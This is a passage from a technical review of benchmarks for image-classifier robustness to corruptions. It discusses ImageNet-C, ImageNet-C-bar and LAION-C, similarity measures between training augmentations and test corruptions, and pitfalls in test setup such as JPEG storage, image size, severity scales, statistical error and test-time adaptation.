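A follow-up paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), extended the calculation to 40 corruptions. Each corruption has a row of 40 overlap scores, and a standard clustering program grouped corruptions with similar rows into six families. Five families are easily recognisable as spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture that would probably split if more corruptions were included.

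They then tested the families on 21 other networks, which differed in design, size and training. For each corruption they recorded how many points of accuracy each network lost, and for each pair of corruptions they calculated the correlation between the two sets of losses. A correlation of 1 means that the losses rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was 0.67 for corruptions in the same family and 0.10 for corruptions in different families. So a network's result on one blur predicts its result on another fairly well, but barely predicts how it handles a change of colour.

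One can therefore build a balanced benchmark by taking the same number of corruptions from every family and making that number as large as possible. The smallest of the six families has three members, so the largest balanced benchmark has 18 corruptions. This method is meant to make benchmark results better predictors of performance on real photographs, but whether it does so is a separate question from whether the benchmark is balanced.

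ImageNet-C's four groups are a poor substitute for these families. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a 2026 study of classifiers that first detect human-readable concepts, takes one corruption from each group (Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression) and adds six sensor and transmission faults that ImageNet-C lacks. The additions widen the range considerably, but three of the four ImageNet-C types overlap because noise, blur and JPEG compression all damage fine texture.

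### Training images that resemble the test

The usual rule for ImageNet-C forbids training on its 15 corruption types, but a developer can follow this rule and still train on very similar corruptions.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that networks can do better on a corruption when their training images resemble it. The paper's networks were trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, each made by overlaying several randomly edited copies of the original, with a single type of edit per network. None of the edits was a blur. Networks trained with geometric edits, such as sliding the picture sideways, still did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, because overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted slightly, look like a picture from a moving camera. Networks trained with colour edits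 did no better than the one trained on clean images.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each edit by its effect on a trained network. Let g(x) be the list of numbers in the network's last layer before its answer. For an edit t, which can be a training edit or a test corruption,

f(t) = the average, over a sample of images x, of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ].

Two edits are similar if f gives similar lists for both, even if their effects on individual pixels are different. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is then

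MSD = the smallest value, over sampled training edits a, of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖,

where the average is over random versions c of the corruption, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. In the main experiment they used 100 images, 100 versions of each corruption and 100,000 training edits.

The measure uses the nearest training edit instead of the average one, and this can change which method looks closer. Suppose f gives only two numbers, and the corruption is at (3, 0):

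| Training method | Its three edits | Distance from the average edit | Distance from the nearest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (3, 1), (0, 5), (−4, 0) | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | (1, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) | 1.9 | 2.0 |

By the average, the narrow method is closer to the corruption. By the nearest edit, the broad one is.

Mintun and colleagues chose the nearest edit because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. In another experiment, they restricted AugMix, which normally produces around five million edits, to a fixed set. About 1,000 random edits were enough to match the full method. Using only the edits most similar to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one point, while using only the least similar reduced it by about five.

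#### Does similarity predict error?

The main test used 2⁹ = 512 networks, one trained with each possible combination of nine basic edits. For every CIFAR-10-C corruption, it compared the networks' errors with the minimal sample distances using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in exactly the same order.

The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the measure fails for brightness because ordinary images vary so much in brightness. The results were similar when they replaced the network that supplies g with one of a different design.

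Some of the resemblances are not obvious. Patch Gaussian, a training method that adds Gaussian noise to square patches of each picture, is close to ImageNet-C's noises, as expected, but also to glass blur. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels at random, so it acts more like noise than blur.

### A second benchmark, equally hard but different

If much of the progress on ImageNet-C comes from training augmentations that resemble its corruptions, that progress should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this.

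They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten strengths each. From these they built 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruption types at five strengths. They kept an ordinary network's average error on each candidate within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, because otherwise the search for unusual corruptions would have picked the harshest ones. They then measured how far each candidate was from ImageNet-C and selected the ten types that added most to the distance on average.

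The chosen corruptions include checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippling light seen at the bottom of a swimming pool. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any special training method performed, so they did not choose corruptions to make those methods fail.

The table shows average error rates, not CEs, for ResNet-50. AutoAugment applies edits that a search program selected to improve clean accuracy.

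| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over the baseline on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 and 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 |
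| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 points on the new set of corruptions. The reversal is clearer on CIFAR-10, where Patch Gaussian has lower error than AutoAugment on the original corruptions (17.0% vs. 19.4%) but higher error on the new ones (23.8% vs. 21.0%).

Every special method has a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, although the two are equally hard for the baseline. The new set may be harder for good networks in general, so Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design. Three had a lower error on the new set, one had nearly the same error, and one had an error about a point higher. One of the five appears to be a DeiT transformer, whose training includes heavy data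 augmentation, so the comparison is imperfect.

Even within ImageNet-C-bar, the ranking depends on which corruptions are included. AutoAugment's advantage comes largely from the checkerboard, possibly because that method's geometric edits also leave empty areas in the picture. Removing the checkerboard and one of the noises, two of the ten corruption types, erases the reversal and nearly all of both methods' gains over the baseline. The error is then 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for the baseline.

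This noise also exposes a weakness in the distance measure. It scatters dark pixels over the picture, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, yet by that measure it was far from every corruption in ImageNet-C. All the special methods did much better on it than the baseline, as they would on a familiar noise.

### What carries over

AugMix and DeepAugment keep well over half of their gains on the new set, and together they lower the error by 9.4 points on corruptions selected for being unlike the old ones. The order of the eight rows also changes less than the reversal suggests, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two columns. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is best on both benchmarks, DeepAugment alone is second and the baseline is last, so all the changes in rank are among the other five rows.

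Broad methods, which apply many kinds of edit, tended to keep more of their gains than Patch Gaussian, which applies one. The minimal sample distance may explain this, since more varied edits are more likely to include one that resembles a corruption nobody anticipated. A few similar examples are enough, so adding unrelated edits does little harm. The benefits are still very uneven. The combined method cut the error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about two on dark sparkles.

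### Holding out unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption testing to ordinary machine learning, treating training edits as training examples and corruption types as test examples. By this analogy, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and several training methods combine only about ten basic edits. With so little data, the standard practice would be to tune on one set of corruptions and keep a different kind for the final test.

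ImageNet-C's four extra corruption types for tuning don't provide a clear separation between tuning and test corruptions. Speckle noise closely resembles the other noises and Gaussian blur the other blurs, so Mintun and colleagues would not expect them to show how a method handles unfamiliar corruptions.

Recent work still relies on these four types. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the 15 main types and tests the second on the four extras. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, a 2026 paper on test-time adaptation, uses a "leave-one-family-out" test but counts each of the 15 types as a family, so when Gaussian noise is left out, shot noise and impulse noise remain. The paper also trains one version on all 15 types and tests it on the four extras. Both are fair tests of whether a method can handle a new variety of a known problem.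 A stricter test would leave out all the noises or all the blurs at once, and the overlapping score offers a way to decide which types belong together.

### Results on several suites since 2025

More researchers now test their methods on several sets of corruptions, and the rankings still change from one set to another. Siedel and colleagues' 2025 work on stylized training images compared AugMix with a combination of Mixup and CutMix. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. The table shows accuracy, so higher is better.

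| Dataset and corruptions | AugMix | Mixup with CutMix | AugMix's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original 15 types | 86.6% | 74.6% | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, C-bar types | 82.5% | 80.3% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, original 15 types | 63.0% | 53.0% | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, C-bar types | 58.3% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, original 15 types | 36.1% | 30.3% | 5.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, C-bar types | 34.0% | 38.2% | −4.2 |

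AugMix's lead shrinks on the new C-bar corruptions in all three datasets, and on Tiny ImageNet AugMix falls behind. A standard benchmark can also understate a method's benefit. On CIFAR-10, random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle in each training picture, raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the original corruptions and by 7.9 on the C-bar corruptions, which include a checkerboard and lines drawn across the picture. On Tiny ImageNet, it gained less than two points on either set.

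Siedel and colleagues' own method, which adds stylized synthetic pictures, showed no such reversal on Tiny ImageNet. On both sets of corruptions, it was more accurate than every rule-based method they tested. It raised accuracy over the baseline by 24.6 points on the original types and 13.7 points on the new ones. The smaller gain on the new types follows the pattern from 2021.

Rankings depend on the underlying images as well as the corruptions. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, found that DeepAugment lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 69.4% to 56.7%, but raised it on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 31.9% and on CIFAR-100-C from 59.1% to 62.3%. The CIFAR-10-C error rose because the network became less accurate overall, with accuracy on clean images falling from 90.3% to 80.9%. DeepAugment still improved retention,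 as the network kept 84% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images instead of 77%.

Yoo and Yoon explain the difference by how much a method changes the training pictures. Their theory predicts that a method improves robustness if some of its altered pictures stay very close to the originals. DeepAugment produced such pictures on ImageNet but hardly any on CIFAR-100. Mintun and colleagues instead measure how similar training edits are to test corruptions. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, closeness to the originals separates most of the helpful methods from the unhelpful ones, but doesn't rank the helpful ones. PixMix mixes fractals and other patterns into the pictures, and its pictures are less close to the originals than AugMix's, but it had a lower error on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, Tiny ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C.

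In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report mCE (lower is better) on four suites: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, the depth-based ImageNet-3DCC, and their own ImageNetV2-C. The last applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types to a newer collection of photographs.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNetV2-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 83.1 |
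| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |

TrivialAugment beats Mixup on three of the four suites but loses by four points on ImageNet-C-bar. The modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with other training improvements, beats every other row on all four suites by a clear margin. Disagreements between suites matter most when methods score similarly, and a large enough improvement can show up on every suite. Harder suites may make some of the smaller differences visible again. Current models score lower on *LAION-C* (2025) than on ImageNet-C, and their scores differ more from one another.

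Averaging over several suites can reintroduce double counting. Yang and colleagues' own method keeps the parts of a network that respond most steadily to corrupted images and makes varied copies of them. Adding it to AugMix improved mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsened it by 0.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The average over the four suites improved by 2.5 points. Two of those suites use the same 15 corruption types, so the average gives those types twice the weight of the unfamiliar ones.

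## Which details of the test setup change the result?

Two papers can name the same benchmark, network and training method and still report different scores. On the ImageNet-C leaderboard of Hendrycks and Dietterich, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has an mCE of 65.3. Yang and colleagues report 72.8 for the same combination. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the improvement from many new methods.

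Training probably explains part of the difference. The leaderboard's network mislabels 22.5% of clean images and the other mislabels 23.8%, so they are two different networks. "AugMix" can also refer either to the full method, which adds an extra term to the training loss, or to training on the edited images without that term, as Mintun and colleagues did, for example.

Even the mCE of a plain ResNet-50 varies. The leaderboard lists it at 76.7, but according to a note below the table, Patch Uniform, listed at 74.3, started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6. Patch Uniform therefore lowered mCE by 6.3 points, not the 2.4 implied by the table.

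### Compressed files or fresh corruptions

ImageNet-C is distributed as JPEG files. JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely, so it alters pixel noise, which is mostly fine detail. Researchers who run the corruption code themselves and pass the images to the network directly from memory test on the unaltered noise.

Since compression smooths noise, the files might seem likely to be easier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found the opposite. They compared two networks of the Inception v3 design, one trained on clean photographs and one on photographs with added Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the noise-trained network was right on 57% of the images in memory and on 10% of the files, although a person can hardly see the difference. The averages over all five severities were:

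| Corruption | In memory, clean-trained | In memory, noise-trained | Files, clean-trained | Files, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | 35.9% | 35.8% |
| Fog | 59.9% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

When the test images are corrupted in memory, training on noise gains 27 points on Gaussian noise and loses about six on contrast and fog. When they are read from saved JPEG files, it gains less than four points and loses almost nothing. The gain is probably smaller because the network learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas JPEG compresses blocks of pixels together, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated.

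Ford and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the standard ImageNet-C files to compression, but image size may have contributed. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the files measure 224 by 224. The clean-trained network lost almost six points even on the mildest contrast setting, where compression should matter little.

*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect with ResNet-50, which normally takes 224-pixel images. Training on noise cut mCE by 2% (from 75.3 to 73.9) on the files with extra compression and by 10% on images without it. The comparison is rough because the two scores use different baselines and the second covers 12 corruption types instead of 15. With the three noise types left out, the reduction was about 1% in both versions, which suggests that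 how the images are stored matters mainly for noise.

Taori and colleagues list the in-memory and stored versions of a corruption as separate tests. Mintun and colleagues corrupt images in memory, so their 58.1% error for an ordinary ResNet-50 isn't directly comparable with the roughly 61% error on the published files. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files store the pixels without compression.

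Classifiers can reasonably be tested on either compressed image files or uncompressed images corrupted in memory, since both kinds of image occur in practice. A phone compresses the noise in its photographs, while an inspection camera in a factory may send uncompressed frames to the classifier. But one method's score on the files can't be fairly compared with another method's score on images corrupted in memory.

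### Image size and the order of steps

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise partly cancels out in the average. If each block of k by k pixels becomes one pixel, independent noise of strength σ falls to

σ after shrinking = σ / k,

ignoring the clipping of extreme values. Halving the width and height of a noisy picture therefore halves the noise. Blur shrinks too, so a smear 14 pixels long becomes one of seven. Reduced contrast stays as it was. An experimenter who corrupts first and shrinks afterwards thus gets weaker noise and blur than one who shrinks first, but the same loss of contrast.

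*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tests on Tiny ImageNet-C because shrinking ImageNet-C could have changed the intended corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply editions for 64-pixel ImageNet and for Inception networks. In an early version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they warned that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

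Cropping can remove a corruption entirely. A common routine for ordinary photographs scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If the image is already 224 by 224, this routine cuts off 14 of the original pixels on each side, or 23% of the picture. The mildest border corruption of Laugros and colleagues, which is ten pixels wide, would disappear. The enlargement also smooths any noise.

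A software update can change how the test images are prepared without changing the dataset's name. The release note for version 3.1.0 of TensorFlow's rebuilt copy of ImageNet-C lists fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, as well as the addition of missing corruptions. Lopes and colleagues used this copy with only 12 corruption types, so they probably had an earlier version. Anyone repeating their test with the current default version would be using different images.

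### Severity has no common unit

The noise settings for CIFAR-10-C are lower than those for ImageNet-C at the same severity number, which makes the CIFAR noise look milder. The shrinking formula gives a different answer. Reducing a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels merges blocks of seven by seven, so the ImageNet noise falls to a seventh:

| Gaussian noise σ | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
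| ImageNet-C, at 224 pixels | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| The same image shrunk to 32 pixels | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-10-C, at 32 pixels | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

At equal image size, CIFAR-10-C's severity 3 is about three times as strong as ImageNet-C's, and stronger even than ImageNet-C's severity 5.

Image similarity measures don't show which comparison is right. PSNR, one of the three that Becker and colleagues used, is 10 × log₁₀(1 / average squared error) for pixel values from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a smaller change. Without clipping, severity 3 noise gives about 15 decibels at ImageNet size and 22 at CIFAR size, so the CIFAR noise is milder by this measure. But PSNR depends only on the average error per pixel, not on how many pixels the object covers.

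Experimenters can also use human viewers to match the strength of different corruptions. They raise the strength of each corruption until people stop recognising the object, and treat those levels as equally strong. But the levels depend on the task and how long people see the image.

Researchers can also use a network's error rate to match the difficulty of test suites, as Mintun and colleagues did when they matched ImageNet-C-bar to ImageNet-C. The matched suites are about equally hard for that network, but not necessarily for others.

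Papers also average over different severity levels. *SwordBench*, for example, drops severity 5. For Ford and colleagues' clean-trained network on the JPEG files, leaving out that level would raise the average accuracy on contrast from 35.9% to 44.1%, and on fog from 52.4% to 54.8%. Contrast gains more because the network's accuracy on it at severity 5 is only 3.4%. Dropping a level therefore changes how corruption types compare as well as the overall score.

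### Fewer classes make an easier test

Many researchers save computing time by using only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which can raise measured accuracy. Suppose a network is given a noisy photograph of a husky and assigns a probability of 0.35 to "malamute", 0.30 to "husky" and 0.20 to "wolf". With all 1,000 classes, its answer is wrong. The same output counts as correct if the subset includes huskies but not malamutes and the experimenter ignores scores for the other classes. It also counts as correct if the classes are grouped into 16 broad categories, because both breeds are "dog". Random guesses are also more likely to be correct when there are fewer classes.

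The effect of using fewer classes depends on which classes remain. A hundred breeds of dog would be a much harder test than a hundred unrelated objects, so two results on "ImageNet-100" are comparable only if both used the same classes. Taori and colleagues publish the list of classes for their 125-class test.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 gives a rough idea of how much the number of classes can matter. In the 2025 results of Siedel and colleagues, AugMix's accuracy on the original 15 corruptions was 24 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. CIFAR-100 also has different photographs and a tenth as many training examples per class, so the number of classes explains only part of the gap.

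Dividing by a baseline network's errors corrects for the number of classes only if the baseline was tested on the same classes. An mCE that divides errors on 100 classes by AlexNet's published errors on 1,000 would make the classifier look much more robust than it is.

### Repeating the training

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that networks with nearly equal accuracy on clean images can differ noticeably on corrupted ones. A developer who tests only on clean images therefore can't tell which network is more robust.

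Mintun and colleagues trained most of their ImageNet networks five times. The standard deviation of the ImageNet-C error across runs was 0.4 points for the ordinary ResNet-50, 0.7 for AugMix and 0.2 for Patch Gaussian. The average errors of AugMix and Patch Gaussian were only 0.1 points apart, so repeating the experiment could easily change their order.

If each method is run once, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For AugMix and the ordinary network, this is √(0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.8 points, so a difference of less than about 1.6 points (two standard deviations) could be due to chance.

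Error on a single corruption varies more between training runs than the average over many corruptions. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's error on one new type of noise had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 0.5 for its average error over all ten new corruptions. If a paper trains each network only once, a three-point gain on one kind of noise may be due to chance.

### How many test images are there really?

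The choice of test images adds a second source of chance. If a classifier is right on a share p of n independently chosen images, the standard error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

An accuracy of 80% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 points.

CIFAR-10-C has 75 corrupted copies of each of its 10,000 photographs, 750,000 images in all. Putting that number into the formula gives a standard error of 0.05 points, which is far too small. A frog that is hard to recognise in light fog is usually also hard to recognise in slight blur, so its copies tend to succeed or fail together. If r is the average correlation between the results on two copies of the same photograph, and m is the number of copies, then

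effective number of images = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

| Correlation r | Effective number of images | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750,000 | 0.05 points |
| 0.3 | about 32,000 | 0.22 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 points |

This assumes that accuracy and correlation are the same for every corruption, which isn't true of real corruptions. The bootstrap is a practical alternative. The experimenter draws 10,000 photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keeps all 75 corrupted copies of each one together, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the score depends on which photographs are in the set.

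Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest, because both tend to fail on the same hard images. If A alone is right on 500 of 10,000 images and B alone is right on 400, A leads by one percentage point, and the standard error of that lead is about √900 / 10,000 = 0.3 points. If each classifier had instead been tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be nearly 0.6 points, too large to tell them apart.

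### Adapting the network during the test

Test-time adaptation changes the test itself. The simplest version recalculates the numbers used by batch normalisation. For each internal signal z, this step computes

z′ = a × (z − μ) / s + b,

where μ is the signal's mean, s is its standard deviation, and a and b are constants learned in training. An ordinary network keeps the μ and s of its training images for good. Corruption shifts the signals, so the old values no longer fit.

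Suppose a network normalizes a signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale of 1 and shift of 0. The signal has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on clean images, and mean 8 and standard deviation 1 in fog. A foggy image with an average signal, 8, should give 0, but the clean-image values give (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5. Adaptation recomputes the mean and standard deviation on a batch of foggy test images, which gives (8 − 8) / 1 = 0. It needs no labels and leaves the network's learned weights unchanged.

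Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 by re-estimating its batch normalization statistics on the corrupted test images. The much larger ResNeXt-101 has the same score without adaptation. For a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, adaptation lowered mCE from 53.6 to 45.4.

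In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues used augmented images only to recalculate a trained network's normalisation values, not to train it. The network still tended to do better on corruptions that resembled the augmentations. Some of the benefit of data augmentation may therefore come from shifting these values.

Adapted scores belong in a separate table because the network has used a batch of other images with the same damage, which an ordinary network doesn't get. ImageNet-C suits this method unusually well because its files are sorted by corruption type and severity, whereas a real camera may deliver a mixture. For example, suppose clean images have a mean of 5. If half the batch is foggy with a mean of 8 and the other half is dark with a mean of 2, the overall mean is also 5, and recalculating it corrects nothing. The recalculated values are also unreliable when the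 batch has only a few images or mostly one class. Adapted scores should therefore be accompanied by the batch size and a description of how the experimenter mixed and ordered the images.

The ImageNet-C leaderboard, last updated in 2022, fixes the network design, the training set and the image size, but it has no rule about adaptation and no column for it. It lists a result of 53.6 without adaptation, but omits the 45.4 that the same training method reached with adaptation.

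## Can training data still be called clean when it comes from the web?

ImageNet-C dates from 2019, when most of the classifiers it was meant to test had been trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and little else. Many vision models are now trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures collected automatically from the web. LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million such pictures, includes blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes, snowstorms and badly compressed thumbnails.

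Web data still counts as clean in the sense used so far, because no experimenter has corrupted it. But a corruption test is supposed to measure how well a model handles types of corruption that were absent from its training data, and web images probably include most of ImageNet-C's 15 types. A high score could mean that the model recognises objects in a way that withstands corruption, or only that it was trained on many similarly corrupted images. The benchmark's rule against training on its corruption types doesn't resolve this, because those types can be in a web training set without anyone having chosen to include them.

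Older models differ only in degree. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web as JPEG files, and some of them are blurred.

### Six distortions meant to be unfamiliar

The 2025 paper *LAION-C* introduced a benchmark of the same name for web-trained models. Its six distortions, each with five severity levels, are so artificial that they should be rare even among hundreds of millions of web images.

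| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Severity 1 to severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes of the local colour | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 rectangles |
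| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness steps |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes 16-by-16-pixel pieces of other photographs at random places | 100 to 1,200 pieces |

The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. For each category they picked 273 validation photographs, checking by hand that none also showed an object from another category. They applied six distortions at five severities to each photograph, producing 131,040 test images.

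They tested 58 vision models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of 48,000 images. Nineteen students provided the human scores. Each saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds after each one to click on a category, which gave 11,400 answers in all. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion.

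The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Guessing would score 6.25%. The two EVA models are large vision transformers. "CLIP ViT-L" is a transformer that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web pictures and that was later trained further on ImageNet.

| | Lines | Mosaic | Glitched | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 53.6% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.4% | 81.0% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
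| EVA02-L | 58.2% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 40.6% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 49.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 22.4% | 55.4% | 98.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 36.5% | 54.2% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.0% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 38.1% | 60.9% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 18.8% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 7.0% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 55.3% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 35.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
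| Average person | 43.6% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 53.1% | 47.0% |

The "best person" row uses the best participant's score for each distortion separately, so no single student scored 55.2% overall. The best models are within five points of the best people on mosaics, lines and glitches, and far ahead on the other three distortions. In 2018, people beat ordinary networks on nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried.

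The models don't seem to reach these scores the way people do. Stickers cover an estimated 66% of the object at the lowest severity and 92% at the highest, and *LAION-C* suggests that some models were using the background that was still visible. Models and people also often failed on different pictures, with agreement of only about 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

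Another possible cause of the EVA models' lead on shapes and stickers is that their training hid patches of each picture and had the network fill them in. They were therefore trained on partly hidden objects, though not these particular ones. That can't be the whole reason, because BEiT-v2-L was trained in a similar way and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

The number of training images doesn't determine the ranking either. A mid-sized transformer trained on a larger, labelled edition of ImageNet scored 47.1% overall. One of similar size that first trained on two billion web images scored 36.4%, although it divides images into coarser patches, which may have lowered its score.

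### Are the distortions really new to the models?

*LAION-C* gives three arguments that its distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One is based on a search of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, which easily turned up pictures with similar damage. This is good evidence that the old corruptions are present, but it doesn't show how common they are or that the new ones are absent. Photo mosaics, for example, are a popular kind of poster. The glitch distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitched pictures, and some of that program's output has probably reached the web.

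The next argument is that LAION-C images are presumably further from current models' training data, because these models do well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. But a model can also fail on a familiar kind of damage. If someone blurs a photograph until only a grey smear is left, every model will fail, however many blurred photographs it has trained on.

LAION-C is also hard by design, because the researchers strengthened each distortion until either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, did no better than chance at severity 5. A steep fall in accuracy towards that level therefore reflects their choice of settings as well as how strange the images are. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem with ImageNet-C-bar by matching its difficulty to ImageNet-C's for an ordinary network.

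The two benchmarks also rank models more similarly than one might expect if exposure had made ImageNet-C meaningless. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, both benchmarks put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order.

The last argument uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two collections of pictures through the features that a trained network computes from them. For a single feature, with mean m and standard deviation s in each collection, it is

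distance = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The full version does the same for many features at once and accounts for the correlations between them. Using a CLIP-trained network, the researchers found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This shows that a typical LAION-C image is unlike a typical web picture, but the web collection could still contain similar images. Suppose the only feature is graininess, which is 0 for a smooth picture and 10 for a grainy one, and every test image is grainy. If the web collection has no grainy pictures, the distance is 10² = 100. If 1% of its pictures are grainy, its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the distance is 9.9² + 1² ≈ 99. The two distances are almost equal, even though 1% of a collection of 400 million pictures is four million grainy examples. A search for LAION-C's nearest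 neighbours in LAION, like Mintun and colleagues' search for the nearest training edit, would be more convincing.

#### What fine-tuning adds

The researchers also wanted to know whether the distorted pictures could be recognised at all, so they continued training ViT-H, a very large CLIP-based transformer, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions applied.

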